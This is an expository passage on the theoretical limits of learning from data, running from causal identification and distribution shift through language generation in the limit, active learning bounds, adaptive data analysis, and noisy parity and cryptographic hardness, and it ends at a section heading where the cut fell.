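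The fourth assumption is an example of the *front-door criterion*, computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for estimating an effect despite a hidden common cause. Suppose the marker falls in 90 percent of those who take the drug and 10 percent of the others. If no hidden factor influences both taking the drug and the marker, the drug causes this difference of 0.8. Among those who took the drug, 72 percent recover if the marker fell and 52 percent if it did not. Among the others, the figures are 48 and 28 percent. The difference is 0.2 in both groups. If hidden factors can connect the marker to recovery only through the choice to take the drug, comparing patients who made the same choice removes the influence of those factors, so the fall in the marker causes the difference. The effect of the drug is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the figures still add up to the hospital's original table.

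Such methods matter most where nobody can run an experiment. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which no researcher may induce to study its effect on the fetus. But the answer can be wrong if the assumed causal diagram is wrong, and more records of the same kind may not reveal the mistake.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The drug example is typical, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe a system by a *structural causal model*. The model has a set of background factors with known probabilities, and a mechanism for each observed variable that computes its value from those factors and from other variables. A complete model answers questions at three levels:

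- observation: how often do patients who take the drug recover?
- intervention: how many would recover if everyone took it?
- counterfactual: would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between observation and intervention. For every model, there is another model that matches it on all observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

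A less familiar limit is that experiments cannot answer some counterfactual questions. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two hypothetical worlds. In the first, half of the patients live and half die, with or without the drug. In the second, half live only if they take the drug and the rest live only if they don't. A perfect randomised trial would show 50 percent survival in both groups in either world. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first world and lived without it in the second. A larger trial could not distinguish the two worlds, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

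A trial that finds an effect leaves a similar gap. Suppose 70 percent of patients recover with the drug and 30 percent recover without it. The share who recover *only because of* the drug is 70 percent minus the share who would recover either way. That second share could be anything from 0 to 30 percent, so the first is between 40 and 70 percent. If the drug prevents nobody from recovering, the first share is exactly 40 percent.

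Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of computing time, memory or data lets a learner move from one level of the hierarchy to the next. The theorem shows that answering higher-level questions with lower-level data requires some additional assumption, but Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible.

Observation alone can sometimes reveal part of a causal diagram, given mild assumptions. Suppose three genes, A, B and C, are each on or off. If A and C are unrelated but each is correlated with B, then B must be an effect of both, provided there are no hidden common causes and no influences that happen to cancel exactly. Other patterns are ambiguous. Suppose instead that B copies A's state and C copies B's, with a 10 percent chance of error at each step. If the first gene in the chain is on half the time, a chain running from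 C to A would produce identical data. An experiment can distinguish the two, because forcing A on turns C on in 82 percent of cells if the chain starts at A, but in 50 percent if it starts at C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that is sure to settle eventually on a causal diagram that fits all the correlations, by choosing one with as few direct links as possible. Both chains fit equally well and have two links each, so this method cannot determine which is correct.

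### Where the data never go

If the drug does nothing and hidden health explains the table, recording each patient's health would not fully solve the hospital's problem. In that case, every healthy patient takes the drug and no frail patient does, so the records would still include no frail patients who took the drug.

A predictor faces the same gap under *distribution shift*, when its new cases come from a different source than its training data. Suppose the chemist's catalogue has no compounds heavier than 500 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and a rule errs on 5 percent of the compounds in it. In a new project, 20 percent of the compounds are heavier than that. The 80 percent that resemble the catalogue's compounds contribute 4 percentage points of error, and the rest contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the risk is between 4 and 24 percent. Testing every compound in the catalogue would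 not narrow that range.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) studies this for decisions such as treatments, where records from one policy are used to estimate how well another would do. Where the old policy never took the action that the new one would take, only the possible range of outcomes limits the answer. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly from case to case narrows that range. If 30 percent of compounds bind at 500 daltons, and that share changes by at most 2 percentage points for every 10 daltons, then between 20 and 40 percent bind at 550. At 650 daltons the range is 0 to 60 percent. The chemist can check this rate of change within the catalogue, but applying it to heavier compounds is an assumption. Goodman's "grue" emeralds are an example of the same problem over time, because every emerald so far was examined before the date on which the colour might change.

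### Showing that every model is wrong

A neural network's error on new compounds is an upper bound on the error of the best network of the same design, as it was for the Bayes error. Showing that *every* network of that design makes errors is harder, because the claim covers infinitely many networks that nobody has tried.

*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) asks when data can show, without any assumption about their source, that no rule in a class is perfect. It considers tests that use n observations. A valid test wrongly rules out a perfect rule at most, say, 5 percent of the time, whatever the source. The answer depends on the class's *interpolation capacity* N, the largest number of observations that the class can always fit perfectly.

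If no rule fits the sample, the matter is settled, because a perfect rule would have fitted it. The difficulty begins when N is larger than n. Imagine N real observations written on cards, with some rule that fits them all. Someone draws n cards and returns each one before drawing the next. For this way of drawing, the source is the pack of cards, and a perfect rule for it exists, so a valid test declares otherwise at most 5 percent of the time. If the cards did not go back, the n draws would be an ordinary sample from the real source. The two ways of drawing differ only if the same card comes up twice, which has a probability of at most n²/(2N). On real data, therefore,

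chance of declaring that no rule is perfect ≤ 5% + n²/(2N),

even if every rule in the class is in fact badly wrong. For a class that can fit 100 million observations, a sample of 1,000 gives a chance of at most 5.5 percent. A test that ignored the data and made the declaration at random 5 percent of the time would do almost as well. Raising the chance to even 50 percent takes at least 9,500 observations.

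When N lies between n and about n², whether the data can show that every model in a class is wrong depends on the class. A decision tree with up to 100,000 different outputs can fit any 1,000 measurements of binding strength. But if such a tree were perfect, 1,000 measurements would have less than a 1 percent chance of all being different, for the same reason that people in a large group tend to share birthdays. If no two measurements are equal, the chemist can conclude that every such tree is wrong. Linear formulas with 101,001 inputs have almost the same capacity, yet if the inputs are normally distributed, no valid test on 1,000 measurements has more than a 10 percent chance of showing that all the formulas are wrong.

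Enough data will overcome this limit if the class has finite capacity, but the limit is permanent if the class can fit any amount of data. The class of all possible labellings can do so when the inputs are so detailed that no two compounds share them. This is why the chemist needed pairs of matching compounds to put a lower bound on the Bayes error.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

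Whether observation can settle a question also depends on what counts as settling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an endless series of swans in which either all but finitely many are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of sightings refutes either hypothesis, because each allows any finite number of exceptions. But an observer who switches answers whenever the other colour exceeds 70 percent of sightings will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, without ever being certain of it.

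In 1967 Mark Gold applied this standard, *identification in the limit*, to languages. A language here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner sees only strings that are in the language. It guesses the language after each one, and succeeds if every guess from some point on is right. Gold proved that no single learner can succeed for all regular languages, a simple type that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

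*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a short proof of such an impossibility, using sets of whole numbers instead of strings. In a simplified version, the list contains "all whole numbers", "0 and above", "−1 and above", "−2 and above", and so on. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and onwards. At some point the learner must guess "0 and above", or it would fail if that were the truth. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on. Continued forever, this reveals every whole number, so the truth is "all whole numbers", but the learner has given wrong answers infinitely often. This differs from non-identifiability in the strict sense because the completed series does determine the language, although no learner can settle on the answer at any finite point.

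However, the learner can easily produce new members of the set, because once it has seen any number, the next one up must also belong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that *generation in the limit*, where the learner eventually produces only new and valid strings, is possible for every list of infinite languages, even if the list itself is infinite.

A learner that goes down the list and switches only when a string refutes its current guess may get stuck on a language that contains the true one and more besides, because no example will ever refute it. Their method instead looks for *critical* languages, those that fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Critical languages are nested, each inside the one before. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because the examples refute every earlier language that does not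 contain it. The learner considers more of the list at each step and generates from the last critical language it finds. From some point on, that language is either the true one or a part of it, though the learner never finds out which.

In exchange, the learner may lose breadth and end up producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language. The corresponding failures in language models are *hallucination* (invalid output) and *mode collapse* (valid but repetitive output). *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies the trade-off between them.

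The theorem also does not specify how many examples the learner needs. In a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) calculated how many guarantee success for a finite list of languages. Suppose that strings consist of the letters a and b, and that two languages both contain every string of up to 20 letters. One also contains all longer strings that start with a, and the other all longer strings that start with b. An opponent can reveal all 2,097,151 shared strings first, and the learner then has no safe guess, because any new string belongs to only one of the two languages. In general, the number of examples needed is one more than the size of the largest *finite* overlap between languages on the list.

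For regular languages, this number can be doubly exponential in the number of languages on the list. Together, several small machines can track as many states as the product of their sizes, so the shared strings can be extremely long, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. For three languages, two letters and machines with five states each, the general bound is 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷ examples. For context-free languages, which allow nested structure such as matching brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number from the grammars, even for just two languages. The proof converts any program that halts after t steps into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient number could therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

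These results are about the worst lists and the most misleading order of examples. Language models learn from ordinary text, which no opponent has arranged, and they write new grammatical sentences after far fewer examples.

Some simpler languages need far fewer examples. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) studied regular languages recognized by machines that never return to a state after leaving it. For three such languages, each with a five-state machine, 8,192 examples are enough. Adding ten false strings to the examples raises this bound by only 30. If the learner may ask once whether a string of its choice belongs to the language, the bound drops to 512.

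## What changes when the learner chooses its observations

Butoi and Cotterell's learner needed thousands fewer examples because it made one query. On some problems, a learner that chooses every observation needs exponentially fewer than one that learns from random examples. Learning theorists call the first approach *active learning* and the second *passive learning*.

Suppose compounds bind when their charge is above t, and charges are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chemist wants to find t to within 0.001. If the chemist tests compounds chosen at random, a good estimate is the midpoint between the highest charge that failed to bind and the lowest that bound. After n tests, the chance that this midpoint is off by more than 0.001 is about e^(−0.002n), so 95 percent confidence takes about 1,500 tests. Most of those tests are wasted on compounds far from t.

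A chemist who can choose the charge starts at 0.5, then tries 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the range that can contain t. After nine tests the range is 1/512 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.001 of t. To find t to within a millionth, the chemist needs about 1.5 million random tests or 19 chosen ones.

No way of choosing tests beats halving here. Eight yes-or-no results have only 256 possible combinations, so a method that uses eight tests can produce at most 256 different estimates. Each estimate is accurate enough for a range of charges 0.002 wide. Together they cover at most 51 percent of the full range, so eight tests are not always enough. In general, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying one rule among M takes at least log₂ M questions, whether a person or an AI system picks them. Working out which questions to ask can also be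 computationally hard. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) shows that, in general, it is NP-hard to guarantee that the number of questions is within a factor smaller than order log |H| of the minimum.

### When the informative cases are hidden

Suppose the chemist can make a compound with any combination of the twenty yes-or-no features, and already has one that binds. The chemist changes one feature of that compound at a time. If the changed compound no longer binds, the rule has a condition on that feature; otherwise it doesn't. Twenty tests identify the rule exactly. Since 2²⁰ rules fit the one known binder, twenty is also the fewest possible.

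The hard part is finding a compound that binds. If the rule has a condition on every feature, only one of the 1,048,576 combinations binds, and each failed test rules out just one of them. But a chemist who accepts a risk of 5 percent can stop searching after 59 random compounds. If at least 5 percent of the catalogue binds, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 59 does. If none does, the chemist predicts that nothing in the catalogue binds. Adding the twenty chosen tests brings the total to at most 79, compared with 500 when every compound is picked at random.

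*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) divides the number of questions into the same two parts for half-spaces, when the inputs are normally distributed and the labels can be noisy. Finding an example of the rarer label takes about 1/p or 1/ε questions, whichever is smaller, where p is that label's share. Locating the boundary then takes a number of questions that grows only with the dimension and a power of log(1/ε). Without noise, the learner could find the rarer label with fewer questions by asking about inputs extremely far from the centre, but even an exponentially small amount of noise makes the answers there useless.

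For some classes, the search takes most of the questions however small ε is. Suppose compounds bind when their charge lies in a single interval, which may be very narrow. If only one of 1,000 compounds with evenly spaced charges binds, the chemist may have to test nearly all of them to find it. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this difficulty with the *star number*, s. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a central rule and, for each input, another rule that disagrees with the central one on that input and none of the others. Thresholds have s = 2, while intervals, half-planes and rectangles have infinite s. Without noise, the number of questions grows like log(1/ε) if s is finite, and at least like 1/ε, as it does for random examples, if s is infinite. Hanneke and Yang credit Sanjoy Dasgupta with discovering in 2005 that most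 classes of interest seem to be of the harder kind.

A prior assumption can move a problem from the hard kind to the easy kind. If the interval is at least 0.1 wide, s is between 20 and 22. The chemist can test at 0.1, 0.2 and so on until a compound binds, then find both ends by halving. This locates both ends to within 0.001 in at most 21 tests. If the interval may be as narrow as 0.002, the scan alone can take about 500 tests. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, likewise greatly reduce the number of labels needed to learn decision trees by assuming that no path tests the same feature twice and that the inputs form a regular grid. They show that both assumptions are essential.

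A learner may also need fewer tests if it can invent its own questions instead of picking them from a fixed pool. Suppose each compound is a point in a square, given by two measurements between 0 and 1, and the compounds that bind lie on one side of a straight line. If all the compounds in the catalogue lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a chemist limited to the catalogue may have to test them all. A chemist who can make new compounds starts with the four corners of the square. If one side of a line contains none of the corners, it contains no part of the square, so these four tests find a binder if there is one. If only some of the corners bind, the result changes along two edges of the square. Repeatedly halving the interval on each of those edges locates the point where the line crosses it to within 0.001, which takes nine tests per edge and brings the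 total to 22.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses half-planes as its main example of this difference. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels if it chooses inputs from a pool, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it can invent them. For intervals, inventing inputs does not help. The paper offers a conjecture about which classes benefit but does not prove it. Invented inputs can also be unnatural. In chemistry, for example, some combinations of measurements may not correspond to any possible compound.

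All these bounds are for the worst case at each ε. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) instead holds the true rule and the distribution fixed. It shows that, without noise and with finite VC dimension, any passive method can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, except in trivial cases. For example, if the true rule is one particular interval, the number of tests needed to find a binder doesn't grow as ε shrinks. After finding one, the learner proceeds by halving.

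### Choosing under noise

If each test result is wrong 11 percent of the time, independently, the chemist can repeat every test and take the majority result. Halving still works, and the number of tests still grows roughly like log(1/ε). The agnostic case is harder, because the results for some compounds may be close to 50/50.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved a lower bound for that case, again using d shattered points, one common and the rest rare. The rare points have a total probability of 2(η + 2ε), where η is the risk of the best rule, and a slightly biased coin decides each rare point's label. The learner may ask for any point's label as often as it likes, but for most of the coins it must work out which way each is biased. With η at 11 percent and ε at 1 percent, each coin gives a 1 either 58 or 42 percent of the time, and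 telling these apart with 5 percent error takes about 110 labels per point. With ε at half a percent it takes about 390, and each further halving of ε multiplies the number of labels by a factor closer to four.

A passive learner pays more because, with ε at 1 percent, only 26 percent of its random draws land on the rare points. The others repeat a label that it already knows. Leaving out constants, the lower bounds are

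dη²/ε² for chosen questions, and dη/ε² for random examples.

For years nobody knew whether every class allows this reduction in labels by a factor of η. Two rules that each err on 11 percent of compounds can disagree about at most 22 percent, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. Only tests on those compounds help decide which rule is better. But other pairs of rules may disagree about other compounds, and together these may include every compound in the catalogue. Earlier analyses therefore contained an extra factor that could cancel the reduction. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed that factor from the leading term for every class. In the agnostic case, the leading term is always smaller than the number of labels passive learning needs, by a factor proportional to η, which at 11 percent is roughly a ninth, up to a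 constant. According to Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, the proof works by isolating regions where the labels vary most, while gradually discarding poor rules.

So the chemist avoids most of the tests but still needs four times as many to halve ε. Hidden cases matter less with noise than without it. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound adds the smaller of s and 1/ε to the noise term. With d = 20, η at 11 percent, ε at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, and leaving out constants, the noise term is about 2,800 and the added term is at most 100. If cases whose labels are close to coin flips are rare enough, choosing the observations can also lower the power of 1/ε in the number of labels needed. At one such noise level, that number grows like 1/ε^1.6 for a passive learner and 1/ε^1.2 for an active one.

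Choosing also biases the sample, since the tested compounds no longer represent the catalogue. Beygelzimer and colleagues correct for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of being chosen, so a compound that had a one-in-four chance of being tested counts four times. In their experiments, a learner that told handwritten 3s from 5s used less than a third of the labels and did about as well as one that saw them all. On five other standard datasets, a variant used between 40 and 82 percent of the labels, and its error was never more than 0.8 percentage points higher than with all of them.

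### Experiments on causes

The hospital cannot find out whether its drug works by choosing which patients' records to read. An experiment changes how the records are produced. If a coin flip decides who takes the drug, a patient's health no longer affects who takes it, so any link between taking the drug and recovering is due to the drug. If the drug works, 70 percent of patients recover with it and 30 percent without it. If hidden health explains the old records, 50 percent recover in both groups. A trial with 70 patients can distinguish these two cases with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either one.

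A biologist may want the causal diagram of a thousand genes rather than one effect. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) gives the number of experiments this takes for N variables. If each experiment randomises at most one variable, the bound is N − 1. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of one another, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. For 1,024 genes, this reduces the bound from 1,023 experiments to 11.

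So few are enough because each gene can be given a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises the genes whose first digit is 1, the second randomises those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them, say A, and not the other, B. Any direct link between them remains in that experiment if A acts on B, and disappears if B acts on A. An eleventh round, without any intervention, shows which genes are directly linked. If an experiment can randomise only 16 genes, the number of experiments rises to 191.

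These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection in which cells end up in the data. They also assume that each experiment has enough cells to measure every correlation reliably, which may be a great many. Randomising 512 genes in the same cell may not be feasible.

### A new instrument

The access model also includes the measuring device, as in quantum physics. Measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, and no device can measure certain pairs of properties together on one copy of the system. Physicists who want to know many properties therefore prepare many copies in the same state. In a conventional experiment, they measure each copy separately and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. In a *quantum-enhanced* experiment, they store copies in a quantum memory and measure several of them jointly.

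Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021; published in *Science* in 2022) that quantum-enhanced experiments need exponentially fewer repetitions for several tasks, including predicting many properties of a state and learning an approximate model of how a system changes over time. For some tasks, processing two copies at a time is enough.

A state of 20 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², basic two-valued properties called Pauli observables. Two of them, P and Q, cannot be measured together if reversing their order introduces a minus sign, PQ = −QP. With two copies of the state, however, it is possible to test only whether P would give the same result on both, and to do the same for Q. These two tests are compatible because reversing their order introduces one minus sign for each copy, and the signs cancel.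 A single joint measurement can therefore perform the test for all 10¹² properties. The results show how strongly each property is biased towards one of its two values, but not which one.

About 380 pairs of copies are enough to distinguish the properties that average zero from those that average at least 0.9 in absolute value, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 95 percent confidence for all 10¹² properties together. With single copies, at most 2²⁰ of the properties can be measured together, so measuring each one even once takes more than a million different measurement settings. Huang and colleagues proved that no conventional strategy avoids the exponential growth. More computing after the measurements does not help, because the results lack the necessary information.

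Huang and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 40 superconducting qubits, enough for two copies of a 20-qubit state, and 1,300 elementary operations. They found a substantial advantage even though the processor was noisy. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) then proved that the advantage can persist when the quantum device is noisy and the conventional experiment is ideal. The experiments did not include loading a state from a natural system into quantum memory, because the processor prepared the states itself. The gain is also specific to certain tasks, since a physicist interested in one known property can measure it on each copy separately.

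### Asking old data new questions

A learner can safely choose its next question based on earlier answers when each answer comes from a new test, but doing so is riskier when all the answers come from one stored dataset.

Suppose the chemist has tested 10,000 compounds, but whether a compound binds is random and no feature predicts it. The chemist checks how often each of 1,000 yes-or-no features agrees with the test results. By chance, each agrees slightly more or less than half the time. The chemist reverses the features that agree less than half the time, then predicts binding by a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote matches about 60 percent of the stored results but only 50 percent of new ones. With 10,000 features, it matches 79 percent of the stored results and still 50 percent of new ones.

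If the chemist had fixed every question in advance, she could have used the same dataset to answer about 10²⁰ of them to within 5 percentage points. When each question can depend on earlier answers, about 250 questions are enough to construct one whose answer is off by that much. The chemist could avoid this by using a fresh portion of the data for each question, like the agent that tests each revision of itself on new examples, but then 10,000 compounds would be enough for only eight questions.

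Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the keeper of the data can do much better by adding a little random noise to each answer. The noise limits how much the chemist can learn about any single record, and therefore about the chance patterns in this particular sample. With n records, a fast method of this kind can answer on the order of n² adaptive questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. A much slower method can answer a number that grows exponentially with n, provided the records are not too long.

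*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, 2014) showed that if secure encryption exists, no fast method can answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Thomas Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n² under the same kind of assumption, so the fast method is close to the best possible.

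Both proofs use an idea from copy protection. A publisher marks each buyer's copy differently, so that if several buyers blend their copies into a pirated version, the marks still identify at least one of them. The stored records correspond to the buyers, and the answers correspond to the pirated version. The analyst encrypts each question so that a fast method can evaluate it only on the stored records, and so must base its answers on them. The answers gradually reveal which records are in the dataset. The analyst can then ask a question for which those records are unrepresentative.

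Steinke and Ullman also give a version that needs no unproved assumption and holds even with unlimited computing time. It requires each record to be long enough to hold a separate key for every question, which takes roughly n² bits when there are n records. With 10,000 records, each would be about 12.5 megabytes, the size of a large medical scan.

| How the questions arise | What 10,000 records can answer | Does it depend on a hardness assumption? |
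|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | About 10²⁰ questions, to within 5 points | No |
| Adaptive, with a fresh portion for each | 8, to within 5 points | No |
| Adaptive, with plain averages over all records | Can fail after about 250, at 5 points | No |
| Adaptive, with a fast method and added noise | Order of n², or 100 million | The method does not, but the proof that no fast method does better does |
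| Adaptive, with unlimited computing and short records | A number exponential in n | No |
| Adaptive, with unlimited computing and records of about n² bits | At most order of n² | No |

The figure of 100 million shows only the order of growth, and the number guaranteed at 5 points may be far smaller. The theorems establish that ten times as many records support about a hundred times as many adaptive questions. The analyst in the proofs also tries to mislead the method, which few researchers do. But the chemist with the 1,000 features wasn't trying to mislead it, and only kept the features that seemed to work and combined them, as many people do with a large table of data.

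## When the data suffice but no fast algorithm is known

A sample can contain enough information to answer a question even when no known algorithm can compute the answer in a reasonable time. The standard example is *noisy parity*.

### Noisy parity

Suppose the chemist records 1,000 yes-or-no features, and a compound binds if it has an odd number of the features on an unknown list. Any set of features could be the list, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, about 10³⁰¹. Each compound has a 50 percent chance of having each feature, independently of the others, and a random 11 percent of the test results are wrong.

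Surprisingly few tests are enough to determine the list. A wrong list gives the same prediction as the right one on exactly half of all compounds, so the chance that a particular wrong list fits m results at least as well as the right one is at most 0.813ᵐ. The sum of this bound over all 10³⁰¹ lists falls below 5 percent at about 3,400 tests. No method can identify the list that reliably with fewer than about 1,900 tests, by Fano's inequality, because each result provides only half a bit of information. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of features.

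Finding the list is hard because a partly correct list predicts results no better than a coin flip, even if it is missing only one feature. Suppose the secret list consists of features 3, 7 and 12. Among compounds that have feature 3, half have an odd number of the three features and half have an even number, and the same is true of compounds that lack it. Knowing about both 3 and 7 doesn't help, because the result still depends on feature 12, which is equally likely to be present or absent. Only combinations of results carry information about the list.

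If there were no noise, combining them would be easy. Each result would be an equation about which features are on the list, and slightly more than 1,000 equations would determine it. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time, would solve them in about a billion steps, or about a second on a laptop. With noise, adding equations also adds up their errors. The sum of 16 results is right only 50.9 percent of the time, and the sum of 100 is right almost exactly half the time. The chemist could instead pick 1,000 results and hope they are all correct, but that happens about once in 4 × 10⁵⁰ attempts.

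Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to keep the sums short. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes their method, which splits the n features into about ½·log₂ n blocks, here five blocks of 200. The method sorts the examples by their last block and adds pairs that match there, which cancels that block. After four rounds, each sum combines 16 examples and involves only the first block. Among enough such sums, some involve a single feature, and a majority vote of about 7,700 of these gives the right answer about that feature 95 percent of the time.

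The cost lies in finding the matching pairs. With blocks of 200 features, the method needs about 2²⁰⁰ examples and at least as many steps. In general, both numbers grow like 2^(n/log n), leaving out constants in the exponent, and nobody knows a method with a fundamentally better growth rate. (For 1,000 features, this version is actually slower than hoping for 1,000 correct results. It pulls ahead at roughly 4,000.)

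### Methods that see only averages

Many methods of data analysis work with averages, such as the share of compounds with feature 7 that bind, rather than combining individual examples in this way. In 1993 Michael Kearns formalised them as *statistical-query* algorithms. Such a learner asks for the average of some quantity over the source, without seeing any examples, and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance, τ. Training a neural network on averages over large batches of data is roughly a statistical-query method.

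For parities, we can prove a limit on these algorithms without any conjecture. Write each label as +1 or −1. The answer to a query depends on the secret list only through the correlation between that list's labels and some function g of the features, with values between −1 and 1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero and they behave like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² lists can therefore have a correlation above τ, and for all the others "no correlation" is an acceptable answer. With τ at 0.001, a query that gets this answer rules out at most a million of the 10³⁰¹ lists, so the learner needs on the order of 10²⁹⁵ queries.

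The statistical-query bound holds even with unlimited computing time and no noise in the test results. Yet Gaussian elimination solves noiseless parity in a second. The bound is therefore a limit of the access model, and the chemist can avoid it by looking at individual examples.

### Rules that look random

Cryptography supplies rules that no fast learner can learn, if the underlying ciphers are secure. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced *pseudorandom functions* in 1984. A secret key selects the function, and anyone with the key can quickly compute the label of any input. Without the key, no fast procedure can tell the function from a table of coin flips, even if it chooses the inputs.

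A key of 128 bits allows only 2¹²⁸ functions, and about 133 labels are normally enough to single out the right one. Searching through all the keys, at a trillion per second, would take about 10¹⁹ years. A fast learner would have to avoid this search, but if it succeeded, the function would not be secure. Suppose that after 10,000 examples it predicted 60 percent of new labels correctly. One could run it on an unknown table and check its next 1,000 predictions. About 600 would be right if the table came from a keyed function, but only about 500 if it consisted of coin flips, and no fast test should be able to tell a secure function from coin flips. Knowing that the true rule has a very short description, which greatly reduced the number of examples needed earlier, is of little help here because nobody can find that description.

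In 1989 Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to simpler classes, including formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", and machines with a fixed amount of memory. One of their constructions uses RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. With the toy key (33, 3), encrypting 5 means cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 26. The learner's example is the input 26 with the label "odd", because 5 is odd. Someone with the secret exponent, 7, can recover 5 by raising 26 to that power and taking the remainder again. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

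Anyone can produce such examples from the public key by encrypting numbers of their own choice. A codebreaker could therefore generate the same training data, so a fast learner that could predict the labels of new inputs would break the cipher. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey this setting, which they call *white-box learning* because the learner has the program that generates its data. They also note that learning unrestricted circuits is intractable under cryptographic conjectures, while more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

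### If P equalled NP

All these cryptographic limits would fail if P equalled NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

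Deciding whether some circuit with at most s gates labels every example correctly is a problem in NP, because a proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it on the examples. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm would solve this problem, and a learner could use it to find the smallest s for which such a circuit exists. The learner could then quickly construct a circuit of that size that fits the data, working out its written description one bit at a time. It would first check whether any such circuit has a description starting with 0. If none does, the first bit must be 1. It would then find each remaining bit in the same way, keeping the bits already found.

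Such a circuit would also predict well. In a circuit of 1,000 gates on 1,000 features, describing each gate takes 11 bits for each of its two inputs and 4 for its type, or about 26,000 bits for the whole circuit. By the earlier description-length bound, 1.8 million examples are enough for 1 percent risk with 95 percent confidence. Pseudorandom functions with small circuits would therefore become learnable. Noise would not prevent this, because the learner could search for a circuit that makes at most a given number of mistakes. For noisy parity, it would search for a list of features instead, and could find the right one quickly from 3,400 test results.

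It would still need at least 1,900, because a fast algorithm adds no information to the test results. For the same reason, P = NP would leave the VC lower bound and Fano's inequality unchanged. The statistical-query bound would also stand, since it counts queries rather than steps. Some computational limits would remain too, such as the lack of an algorithm that always finds the shortest program that fits the data. And a polynomial-time algorithm can be far too slow in practice if the exponent is large.

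The same argument explains why limits on learning time are mostly conjectures. If P = NP would make small circuits learnable, a proof that they are hard to learn would also prove that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow's post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity blog, 2016) explains that complexity theory has no tools for proving strong lower bounds on computing time and so relies on assumptions.

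P ≠ NP would not be enough to make learning hard, because problems in NP might be hard only in rare cases, and then secure ciphers would not exist. Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in such respects, and Goldberg and colleagues note that nobody knows which one is ours. They approach the question through *meta-complexity*, the study of how hard it is to tell whether an object, such as a table of labels, has a short description. In many settings, an algorithm that separates tables with short descriptions from random ones can be turned into a learner. The argument about pseudorandom functions went in the other direction, turning a learner into such a test.

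*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a draft published on Gasarch and Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which "is not mathematical evidence", and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. For some narrower assumptions, the only evidence is the record of failed attempts.

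### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

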